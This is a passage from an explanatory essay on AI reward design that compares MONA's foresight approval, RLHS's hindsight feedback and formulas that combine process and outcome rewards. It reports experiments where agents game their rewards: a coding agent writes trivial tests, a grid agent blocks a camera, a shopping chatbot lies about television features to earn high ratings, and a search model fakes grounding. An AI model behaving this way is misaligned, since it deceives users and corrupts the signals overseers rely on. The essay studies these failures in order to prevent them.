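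The results were about 7.5 times more likely if sequencing had no benefit than if it had one. When the researchers excluded participants who had made mistakes with the tool, that ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence of no benefit. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have detected a large benefit but might have missed a small one.

The study also didn't test a locked verdict, because participants didn't record an overall judgment of their own before reading the irrelevant details. The offender was fictional, so nobody could check whose final assessment was right, although such tools generally predict reoffending better than less structured methods do.

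A better experiment would use decisions whose quality the researchers had set in advance, as in the Dutch study of doctors. Some reviewers would never learn the outcome, and others would see it along with the file. The rest would learn it after reading the file, and half of them would rate the decision before learning it. Comparing those two halves would show the effect of stating a verdict first. If the effect is about as large as in the Polish cases, researchers would need roughly 400 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

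### Ways to keep the stages apart

A company can give the file and the outcome to a new reviewer who never sees the first verdict. This reviewer has no earlier number to anchor on, defend or react against, but is fully exposed to outcome bias. The company must also pay for a second reading of the whole file. The two verdicts will also differ partly because different people gave them. In the statistical model's base case, two blind ratings of the same decision would be more than a point apart 48% of the time. So if the second reviewer's rating is a point lower, the company can't tell whether the bankruptcy caused the drop.

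When the judge is a model, a developer can get a second verdict that isn't influenced by the first without changing judges. The developer sends the file and the outcome in a new request that leaves out the first verdict. Because a model's answers vary, the developer should repeat the requests with and without the outcome many times and compare the average scores, which would show how much the outcome changes that model's score.

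Having a model judge the file again without seeing its first verdict takes more computing, which could be substantial for long files. A model that misreads the file once will probably misread it again, so two similar scores don't confirm that either is right. If the verdicts differ, the model can't explain why, because it can't see the first one.

Human reviewers can't erase their memory of a first verdict, but a delay can weaken it. When the same person reads a medical scan more than once, the FDA advises leaving enough time between readings to reduce recall, using separate pages of the form, and keeping readers from seeing their earlier findings. This suits readers who work through many scans in random order. But a reviewer who spent a week on one timber contract will remember what they concluded, and a long wait also delays any lesson for the company.

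Hiding the earlier verdict also conflicts with asking reviewers to explain their changes. To do both, the company could collect the second rating while the first is still hidden, then show the reviewer both ratings and ask about the difference. The explanation might be a rationalisation, but it would come too late to affect either rating.

The company can replace the second judgment with a fixed formula that combines the locked rating *p* with the outcome *y*, using weights chosen in advance. This takes almost no work per case, but the company needs a good estimate of how much luck affects its results. Suppose it assumes a luck variance of 4 and uses the formula 0.444*p* + 0.111*y*, when the true variance is 16. The error variance of its combined score would be 0.593, compared with 0.5 if it had ignored the outcome.

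A formula also can't show that a bankruptcy raises questions about the supplier's accounts. Someone still has to look at the outcome to identify those questions, but they can list them without rating the decision again.

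## Training AI on foresight or on hindsight

A company that reviews a timber contract can keep one verdict made without knowing the outcome and another made after learning it, then decide how to use them. Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings have less freedom, because each rating becomes a reward and changes how the system behaves. They have to decide beforehand whether the rater should see the outcome.

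MONA, a 2025 proposal from Google DeepMind, uses foresight approval, in which an overseer rates each action by how useful it looks, without seeing its consequences. RLHS, proposed the same year at Princeton University, takes the opposite approach, hindsight feedback, in which raters see simulated consequences before rating.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) at a machine-learning conference in 2025. It is designed to counter multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

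In one experiment, an agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. Most of its reward depends on how many of its own tests the solution passes. A second model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The agent can therefore write ten correct but trivial tests and a program that does little more than pass them.

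Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this. At each step *i*, it favours the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *r* is the reward and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. The second term is the reward the agent can expect from all later steps. MONA drops that term and favours the action that maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

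where *r_I* is the immediate reward and *r_A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In the coding experiment, the test score counts a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, adding 0.09 to the reward, and the agent's programs pass 70% of thorough tests and all trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.79 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so ordinary training makes trivial tests more common. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.09 either way, so training does not push the agent towards trivial tests. This works even though the overseer has not noticed that trivial tests are a problem.

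In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways for an agent to acquire foresight. The training algorithm can discover which early actions lead to later rewards, whether or not anyone understands why, or a person can reward actions that they expect to have good results. MONA uses only the second, so the agent has a reason to learn long-term plans only when they make sense to the overseer.

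Farquhar and colleagues also prove a formal version of this claim. In their analysis, an agent has an incentive to control anything through which its action can affect its reward. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits this to the current step's situation, immediate reward and approval. The incentive to influence approval still gives the agent a reason to make an action look better than it is.

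To judge an action, the overseer may read the agent's explanation of it, spend weeks researching it or ask a language model to assess it. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the action, because that would restore the link between early actions and later results.

### Weak tests and a blocked camera

In the coding experiment, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step influenced what the agent learned about the first.

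After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training usually wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting task, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests but lower on separate, high-quality tests that it never saw.

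The overseer's score ignored test coverage, so MONA left the agent's existing test-writing habits unchanged, and those were good enough. A model that tended to write weak tests would probably have kept doing so unless the overseer gave credit for coverage.

The Camera Dropbox experiment used a simpler agent on a grid of 16 squares. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver two. If delivering one box takes 5 moves and blocking the camera to deliver two takes 20, the agent earns 0.95 points for delivering one and 1.80 for delivering two.

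Here the researchers calculated the approval from a strategy that plays as intended. An agent that considered only one step at a time delivered a single box. Agents that optimised over more steps used the trick more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed at all, but even with large errors it did well without the trick at some settings.

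MONA also worked on an agent that used the trick every time before training began. The agent stopped using the trick and learned to deliver one box. MONA's success in this case can't be explained merely by steering the agent away from ever trying the hack, since the agent was already using it. However, the approval came from a perfect player.

In another experiment, two agents bid in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

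### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents won't learn strategies that overseers can't understand, including very good ones. They doubt that MONA could produce a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

The loss depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval correctly measures how well the best possible player would do after each action, MONA finds the best strategy. If it measures how well a particular expert would do from there, the agent performs at least as well as that expert. It can do better because it picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position, which the expert might not have chosen. An agent may also work much faster than its overseer, or think of a new strategy and explain why it should work.

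One reader of the blog post objected that such training would produce actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. Shah, who co-wrote the post, replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". The next sensible action would be to go back, and an overseer who can see what has happened so far is unlikely to approve the same mistake again. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on results.

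That answer is plausible for a task in which each mistake does little harm and soon becomes obvious, but it is less reassuring for a long research project, where an overseer might approve a hundred reasonable-looking steps in an unproductive direction.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous, if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate. They also don't guarantee that MONA prevents longer hacks. Each action in a series could look best to the overseer even though the series adds up to a bad plan, or the agent might pursue a long-term goal that its training never rewarded.

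In 2025, MONA's designers advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended that developers instead watch for reward hacking and correct it. They intended MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect or correct, and for special cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

### Showing raters what happened next

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the chatbot's answers, and their judgments become rewards. They usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, so they have to guess whether it will turn out to be useful.

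In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on a rater's guess about how advice will turn out lets a chatbot raise its rating by influencing that guess. In their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a model simulates what the user does with the advice and how that turns out, and the rater sees the simulation before judging.

They define two values for the same conversation:

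foresight value = Σ_s b(s) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ_s P(s) · EU(s, z)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, and *EU* is the benefit the user can expect in that state, given their state of mind *z* after the conversation. *b(s)* is the probability the user now gives to that state. *P(s)* is the state's probability under a separate model of the world, which developers can keep independent of what the chatbot told the user.

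Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot says that a certain television has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If the chance of 8K is only 20% under the world model, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60. An honest answer that led the customer to buy nothing would be worth 0 on both measures. The false assurance therefore scores higher than the honest answer when rated by foresight but lower when rated by hindsight.

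The chatbot can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer does. That is desirable, since good advice is supposed to lead to good decisions.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the feedback for training.

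They measured true utility much as in the example, except that the score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television cost $1,438 and the customer bought a different one for $1,860, the score was 0.77.

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell. The table gives the final results for a shopping chatbot based on Llama 2, a small open model. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1. PPO generates new answers during training, and DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

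| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have done better to ignore the chatbot and buy nothing. Hindsight feedback made the advice slightly better than no advice. With the chatbot's own small model in place of the large simulator, true utility under PPO was 0.12, so a less accurate simulation kept much of the benefit.

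They then tested two versions of a newer chatbot, based on Llama 3, on 200 people. Each person shopped for one item, read answers that the chatbot had generated beforehand and rated the service. Those who bought the item then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
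|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one gave much worse advice. The differences in the other rows are large, but each of the 200 people shopped in one of only ten scenarios, so the study is better evidence about those ten sets of answers than about shopping advice in general.

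The feedback used in training also came from a model rather than from people. To check this feedback, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority's preference matched the model's every time. This is reassuring, but the model could easily match the majority in all ten scenarios even if they disagreed in one case out of ten in general.

Outcome bias does less damage here than in a review of one decision. If a chatbot guesses that a television has 8K and happens to be right, a rater who sees the result will wrongly reward the guess. But training used 10,000 comparisons for each task, and over that many cases, habitual guessing is wrong often enough to lower the chatbot's average reward.

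### What hindsight leaves out

Buyers learn about the product they bought but not about the alternatives. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One model cost $770 and another cost $950, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable one. The customer bought a dishwasher that worked as promised and had no reason to complain, although the true utility was only 0.81. Raters who saw the details of every option could have caught the chatbot's error.

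Hindsight can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues calculate how far a comparison between two chatbots can be wrong if raters see only the first *N* steps of what follows. The error is at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where *R* is the range of possible rewards at each step and *γ* is again the discount. With *γ* at 0.9 and *R* at 1, the most that could be at stake over all time is 10. Raters who see nothing beyond the first step could be wrong by up to 9, those who see ten further steps by 3.1, and those who see fifty by 0.05. Raters would therefore need a long simulation to judge advice about a career or a mortgage.

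This calculation assumes that the simulation is accurate. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot gains nothing from trying to distort the world model, because the model does not depend on the chatbot's answers. The chatbot could still learn to exploit mistakes that the world model already makes. If the world model treated every television with an unlisted resolution as 8K, training would reward the chatbot for recommending those televisions.

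### Misleading answers and misleading plans

Farquhar and colleagues replied briefly to RLHS in their own paper. They describe it as a remedy for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which a model can do in a single response. They worry that hindsight feedback makes multi-step hacks possible again. In one of their experiments, hacking returned when they calculated approval by having a separate, fixed model finish the task and scoring the result. For systems far more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight, which gives human raters tools and AI assistance so that they can judge harder cases.

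The two methods address different failures:

| | Foresight approval, one step at a time | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot lies about a television | Rewards the lie if the rater believes it | Penalises the lie when the outcome exposes it |
| A coding agent writes weak tests, then a program that passes only those | Gives the agent no reason to weaken the tests | Rewards the plan if those tests define success |

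The Princeton results point to a risk in foresight approval. Immediate ratings of a chatbot are a simple form of foresight approval, because the rater judges one response by its apparent usefulness and never sees the consequences. The customers gave the worse chatbot a slightly higher first rating because it had product information that they lacked. A developer using MONA could answer that the overseer should be someone with access to the product details rather than the customer. That would work for televisions, but finding such an overseer gets harder as the agent gains more information than any available overseer has.

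The DeepMind results show a similar risk in using hindsight. Hindsight works well in the shopping task because success is easy to define and outside the chatbot's control. The television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. In the coding task, however, the agent writes the tests that determine whether it has succeeded. If the developers had scored its programs on separate, thorough tests, weak programs would have been penalised. But developers who have such tests have less need for MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues consider most valuable when measures of the outcome are imperfect.

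The choice between foresight and hindsight depends on whether the overseer's prediction or the measure of the result is harder for the agent to corrupt. Both may be easy to corrupt when the task has many steps and the agent is persuasive, but neither the MONA team nor the RLHS team tested that case. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same task.

### From prediction to achieved outcomes

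Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task personally | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
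| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or in reality, and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the AI system finish the task in a simulation and scores the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
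| Has the AI system finish the task in reality and scores the result | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out. They used this option in their main experiments.

The third option can still do harm, even though nobody observes a result, because a good prediction of a flawed measure has the same flaw. Suppose an overseer asks traders to bet on how well a coding agent's program will score on a set of tests. Traders who notice that the tests are trivial will bet on a high score, and the overseer will approve the tests without learning why the traders were confident. The overseer would do better to ask whether the program will solve the problem, if the traders can later find out.

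RLHS is closest to the fourth option, except that a simulated customer finishes the task instead of the overseer. The customer can complete a bad plan without realizing it is bad, as the buyer of the $950 dishwasher did.

The rule against observed consequences also has a practical exception. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This prevents many simple mistakes, and he considered it safe. The overseer still has to predict the rest of the task.

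Farquhar and colleagues rule out step-by-step rewards that developers work out backwards from the final result. Researchers continue to develop such methods. *RELACE* (2026), for example, describes a way to credit the individual actions of a language agent on a long task. After the task ends, the method adds the final outcome to the information the agent had at each step, then measures how much this changes the score that the same model gives to the action it took. Each action gets a separate signal that comes from the result, although it may look like a judgment of the process. If the agent reached a good result by corrupting the measure of success, the method could credit its early actions for that.

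### A small test of learned approval

In the original Camera Dropbox experiment, the approval came from a strategy that already played perfectly. Real overseers don't have such a strategy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that approval with approval a program had learned from examples. One part of the program estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended play, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

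| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data DeepMind had released, so they are not an independent replication. The third column is Heath's own result. The agent never used the trick, but it also didn't do what the designers intended in 88% of games.

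Heath warns that this agent may have had too little training. It received about 0.15% as much training as the other agents, and an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. With more training, it might learn to play as intended or discover the trick. Most of the settings Heath tried had only one run, so chance could also explain some of the differences between them. The test therefore doesn't show either that learned approval is safe or that it makes agents incapable.

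It also made the overseer's job easier, because the program learned from examples that distinguished the camera trick from intended play. Making such examples requires someone who can already recognise the trick, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise it. In a test closer to that situation, the program would learn only from people's opinions of which moves look useful, and those people wouldn't know that the camera could be blocked.

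## Reward formulas that combine process and outcome

A developer who has both a process score and a measured result can combine them in one reward. Several studies published in 2026 do this with formulas that give very different rewards to a well-reasoned attempt that fails.

All of these studies use versions of GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts by the model at the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and usually divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

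### Weighted sums

The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

R = λ · process + (1 − λ) · outcome

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tried several values of λ when training a very small language model on school maths. The process score was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. The outcome score was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

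Suppose one solution gets four of five steps right but ends with a wrong answer, so it scores 0.8 for process and 0 for outcome. Another reaches the right answer, but only two of its five steps match the reference, so it scores 0.4 for process and 1 for outcome. The table shows the reward each solution would earn, along with the accuracy of the models that Palandye and colleagues trained.

| Process / outcome weight | Wrong answer, good steps | Right answer, few matching steps | Accuracy after training |
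|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 49.30% |
| 0 / 1 | 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The wrong answer gets a higher reward whenever λ is above about 0.71, yet weights in that range produced the most accurate models. This is probably because a match with a correct calculation is hard to fake, and rewarding one gives a weak model some guidance on problems it can't yet solve.

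In a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were also logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the 0.9/0.1 mixture. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the 0.1/0.9 mixture did worse than outcome-only training because the two signals conflicted. They trained each model only once, so chance could also explain the difference.

The weights in the formula can also be misleading. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, so the outcome score has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the process scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal weights, the outcome influences the comparison between attempts five times as much.

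When every attempt fails, the size of the process weight makes no difference. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem, both wrong, with process scores of 0.2 and 0.8. At λ = 0.1 they earn 0.02 and 0.08, and at λ = 0.9 they earn 0.18 and 0.72. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, both pairs become −1 and +1. So even with a tiny process weight, the process scores alone determine what the model learns from that problem.

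Combining process and outcome scores is harmful when the process score is easy to earn without solving the problem. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was an answer score plus a grounding score, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. An answer counted as grounded if its words appeared in the retrieved text.

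Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to look like a careful researcher without finding the right answers. Many of Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, so chance may explain part of the fall. But training then collapsed, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the model's maximum output length.

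Verma's conclusion that changing the weights only moves the problem is correct for tasks where every attempt fails. It is too strong for tasks where some attempts succeed, because a large enough outcome weight ensures that right answers earn more than wrong ones.

### Paying for process only when the answer is right

An outcome gate pays nothing for good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, use this one:

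R = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p / 4) if the answer is correct

R = 0 if it is wrong

Here *p* is a judge model's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5. A correct answer with a rating of 2 earns 0.8, and one with a rating of 4 or 5 earns 1. A wrong answer with a rating of 3 earns nothing, but it would earn 0.3 under a plain sum with the same weights.

Tu and colleagues used three-part exam problems whose last part usually asks for a proof. The question states what the model has to prove, so a model could copy that statement as its conclusion and write invalid steps before it. During training, but not testing, the model also saw solutions to the earlier parts.

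The model solved 45.65% of the 46 test problems with the gate, 41.30% with a softer gate that allowed some reward for wrong answers, and 39.13% with no gate. The difference between the gate and no gate was only three problems. In three training runs with the gate, the model solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. The result favours the gate, but the test is too small to show how much it helps.

Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers received a process rating of at least 3, which Tu and colleagues count as high. They had told the judge never to rate a wrong answer above 3, so all of these answers got the maximum. A judge without that limit might have rated some of them higher.

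Verma uses a gradual gate, because answers to search questions can be partly right:

R = F + F · σ(F) · B

*F* measures how closely the answer's words match the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and *B* is the total score for behaviour. The logistic function, σ, rises from 0.5 at *F* = 0 to 0.73 at *F* = 1. When *B* is 0.4, the reward is 0 for a wrong answer (*F* = 0), 0.62 for a half-right one (*F* = 0.5) and 1.29 for a right one (*F* = 1).

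Verma reports that this gate stopped the reward hacking and that a run without it did worse, but gives no accuracy figures for that comparison. Two later evaluations of the gated agent also gave different average accuracies, 30.8% and 23.1%.

The gradual gate also cancels a negative *B* when the answer is wrong, so an agent that repeats the same search a dozen times and then answers wrongly earns 0, the same as one that searched carefully and failed. Verma advises developers of similar agents to keep penalties for unsafe, malformed and repeated actions outside the gate.

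A gate also doesn't protect correct answers that use an unfamiliar method. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to reason about images with this formula:

R = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · correct + 0.75 · correct · steps · (1 + 0.15 · consistent)

The *steps* score is the share of the model's intermediate results that match a reference solution. The other scores are 1 or 0, and *consistent* means that the final answer agrees with the last step. A correct solution gets a reward of 1.21 if it follows the reference exactly, but only 0.35 if it takes another route and has no matching results. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.10.

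Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four follow the reference, one succeeds by another route and three are wrong. The average reward is 0.69, and the unfamiliar solution scores below that, so GRPO would make it less likely even though it is correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternative derivations may not get full credit. The judges discussed earlier underrated unfamiliar plans because they found them hard to read, but this formula would underrate them even if every step were easy to check.

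### When nearly every attempt fails

With a gated reward, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails completely. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Verma warns that a gate can fix reward hacking on moderately hard tasks but stop learning on very hard ones. The suggested remedies are to train on worked examples first, give partial credit for the answer, or start with easier problems. For agents that take many steps, a developer could also reward progress that a program can verify, such as correct values in a form.

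In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one maths training set and 82.9% in a harder one. After one round of outcome-only training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

Their method reverses the usual gate. If some attempts succeed and others fail, only the outcome counts. If all fail, a process reward model, meaning a model trained to score individual steps, supplies the reward. The credit for step *j* is the total score of that step and all later ones:

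c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where *S* is the number of steps. The algorithm then subtracts the average credit and divides by the spread.

Suppose one failed attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. If each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, the first attempt's credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, and the second's are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.7. The second attempt's first step gets more credit despite its lower score because the steps after it scored higher in total.

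Under this formula, however, the last step of the better attempt receives less than the average credit of 1.15 despite its good score, because no steps follow it. If step scores are never negative, adding steps also raises the credit of every earlier step, which could encourage padding.

Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for the small model and 12% for a larger one. These figures average the relative improvements on six tests, so a rise from two to three correct answers out of 30 counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. When the small model trained on process scores alone, it averaged 21.7%, below the outcome-only result. Adding a weighted outcome reward to the process score on every problem, with no gate, didn't consistently help either.

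They also used two process reward models to rate solutions to hard problems. Training with the first model's overall rating as the whole reward raised that rating to 0.51, but the second model gave the same solutions only 0.03. With the gated method, the first model's rating was 0.20 and the second's was 0.14. A high rating from the scorer used in training and a low one from another scorer is a warning that the trained model may have learned to exploit the first scorer.

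Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use process scores on every problem but remove the general benefit they give to wrong answers:

A = A_outcome + λ · S′

*A* is the attempt's final advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that attempt. *A_outcome* is the advantage from the outcome alone. For a right answer, *S′* is the process score. For a wrong answer, *S′* is the process score minus the average process score of all the wrong answers to that problem.

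In one example, a model had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and answered 0.75, but the correct answer is about 0.81. Its reasoning looked orderly and scored 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong answers to that problem.

Suppose two of eight attempts were right and λ is 1. The outcome alone gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. Adding the full process score would raise this solution's advantage to +0.16, so training would make a wrong solution more likely. Subtracting the average process score first leaves a bonus of 0.093 and an advantage of −0.48. If all eight attempts had failed, the outcome advantage would be zero, and training would favor the better-reasoned failures.

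On one set of 500 maths problems, outcome-only training reached 68.4%, this method reached 74.9%, and the version that added the full process scores reached 67.8%. The same process scores therefore helped or hurt depending on how the formula used them. On a 2025 competition test, however, this method scored 10.7%, below the 12.3% for outcome-only training. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues note that running the process scorer can substantially increase the computation needed for training, which their efficiency comparisons don't fully include.

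### Scaling a market return

A loss on a share may be bad luck, unlike a wrong answer to a maths problem, which shows that the solution contains a mistake. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose shares from daily financial news. The return, *r*, was the shares' gain or loss over ten days compared with a market index, after trading costs. A judge model gave the reasoning a score, *s*, from 0 to 1, based on how well the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed.

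They tested two ways of combining these. One adds a fixed bonus for reasoning:

R = r + 2s

The other scales the return:

R = r(0.5 + s) for a gain

R = r(2 − s) for a loss

Good reasoning increases the reward for a gain and reduces the penalty for a loss. The table shows the reward or penalty for a one-unit gain or loss.

| | Return only | Fixed bonus | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning (s = 0.9), gain | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
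| Good reasoning (s = 0.9), loss | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Poor reasoning (s = 0.1), gain | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Poor reasoning (s = 0.1), loss | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.9 |

With the scaled return, the well-reasoned loss earns −1.1 and the poorly reasoned gain earns +0.6, so a lucky guess still beats an unlucky but careful decision. The formula can be rewritten as

R = 1.25r + (s − 0.75) · |r|

where |r| is the size of the gain or loss. For a one-unit move, the difference between a gain and a loss is always 2.5, while the quality of the reasoning can change the reward by at most 1. With returns alone, the difference between a gain and a loss would be only 2. In these terms, the scaled formula gives luck more influence, although it also pays for good reasoning.

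The rewritten formula shows another problem, which is that training can favour more volatile shares even when they earn no more on average. Suppose two choices both have perfect reasoning scores and equal chances of a gain or a loss, but one share moves by 1% and the other by 5%. Neither makes money on average, yet the average rewards are 0.25 and 1.25. The more volatile share gets the higher average reward whenever the reasoning score is above 0.75.

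Sun and colleagues also tested multiplying *r* by *s*. Under that formula, a loss of one unit gives a reward of −0.9 with good reasoning and −0.1 with poor reasoning, so the model earns a higher reward by justifying losing choices badly. The model's average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable decisions and 0.578 on losing ones. With the scaled formula above, the score on losing decisions was 0.966.

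All the training used Chinese shares. The tests covered Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025.

| | No training | Return only | Fixed bonus | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, Chinese shares | 32.60% | 37.62% | 39.38% | 37.76% |
| Return, US shares | 16.90% | 12.63% | 11.40% | 15.34% |
| Reasoning score, Chinese shares | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Reasoning score, US shares | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

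In China, models trained with the scaled formula earned almost exactly the same return as those trained on returns alone. In the US they earned 2.7 percentage points more, but their results across five training runs had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The untrained model did best in the US, which suggests that what the other models learned from Chinese shares did not transfer.

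The formulas had a much clearer effect on the reasoning. On Chinese shares, return-only training halved the reasoning score, while both combined formulas raised it slightly. Someone who has to check the model's recommendations would value better reasoning even if profits were the same. But the reasoning score measures what the combined formulas rewarded, so an independent judge would provide better evidence. Four months is also too short to show how any of these models would do in a falling market.

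### Whether a failure proves a mistake

An outcome gate suits maths because a wrong answer shows that something in the solution was wrong, provided the answer key is right. The model may still have reached a right answer by guessing or by making two errors that cancelled out. It therefore makes sense to check the reasoning behind right answers and to give no reward for wrong ones.

A gate is unsuitable when a sound decision can fail through bad luck. In the bypass case, a gated reward would give the physician's reasoning no credit whenever the patient died, which would build outcome bias into the reward.

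Training on many cases averages out some of this bias. Suppose careful decisions score 0.9 for reasoning and succeed 60% of the time, while careless ones score 0.1 and succeed 50% of the time. If a gated formula gives the process score after a success and zero after a failure, careful decisions average 0.54 and careless ones 0.05. The formula still favors careful decisions, although luck slows learning.

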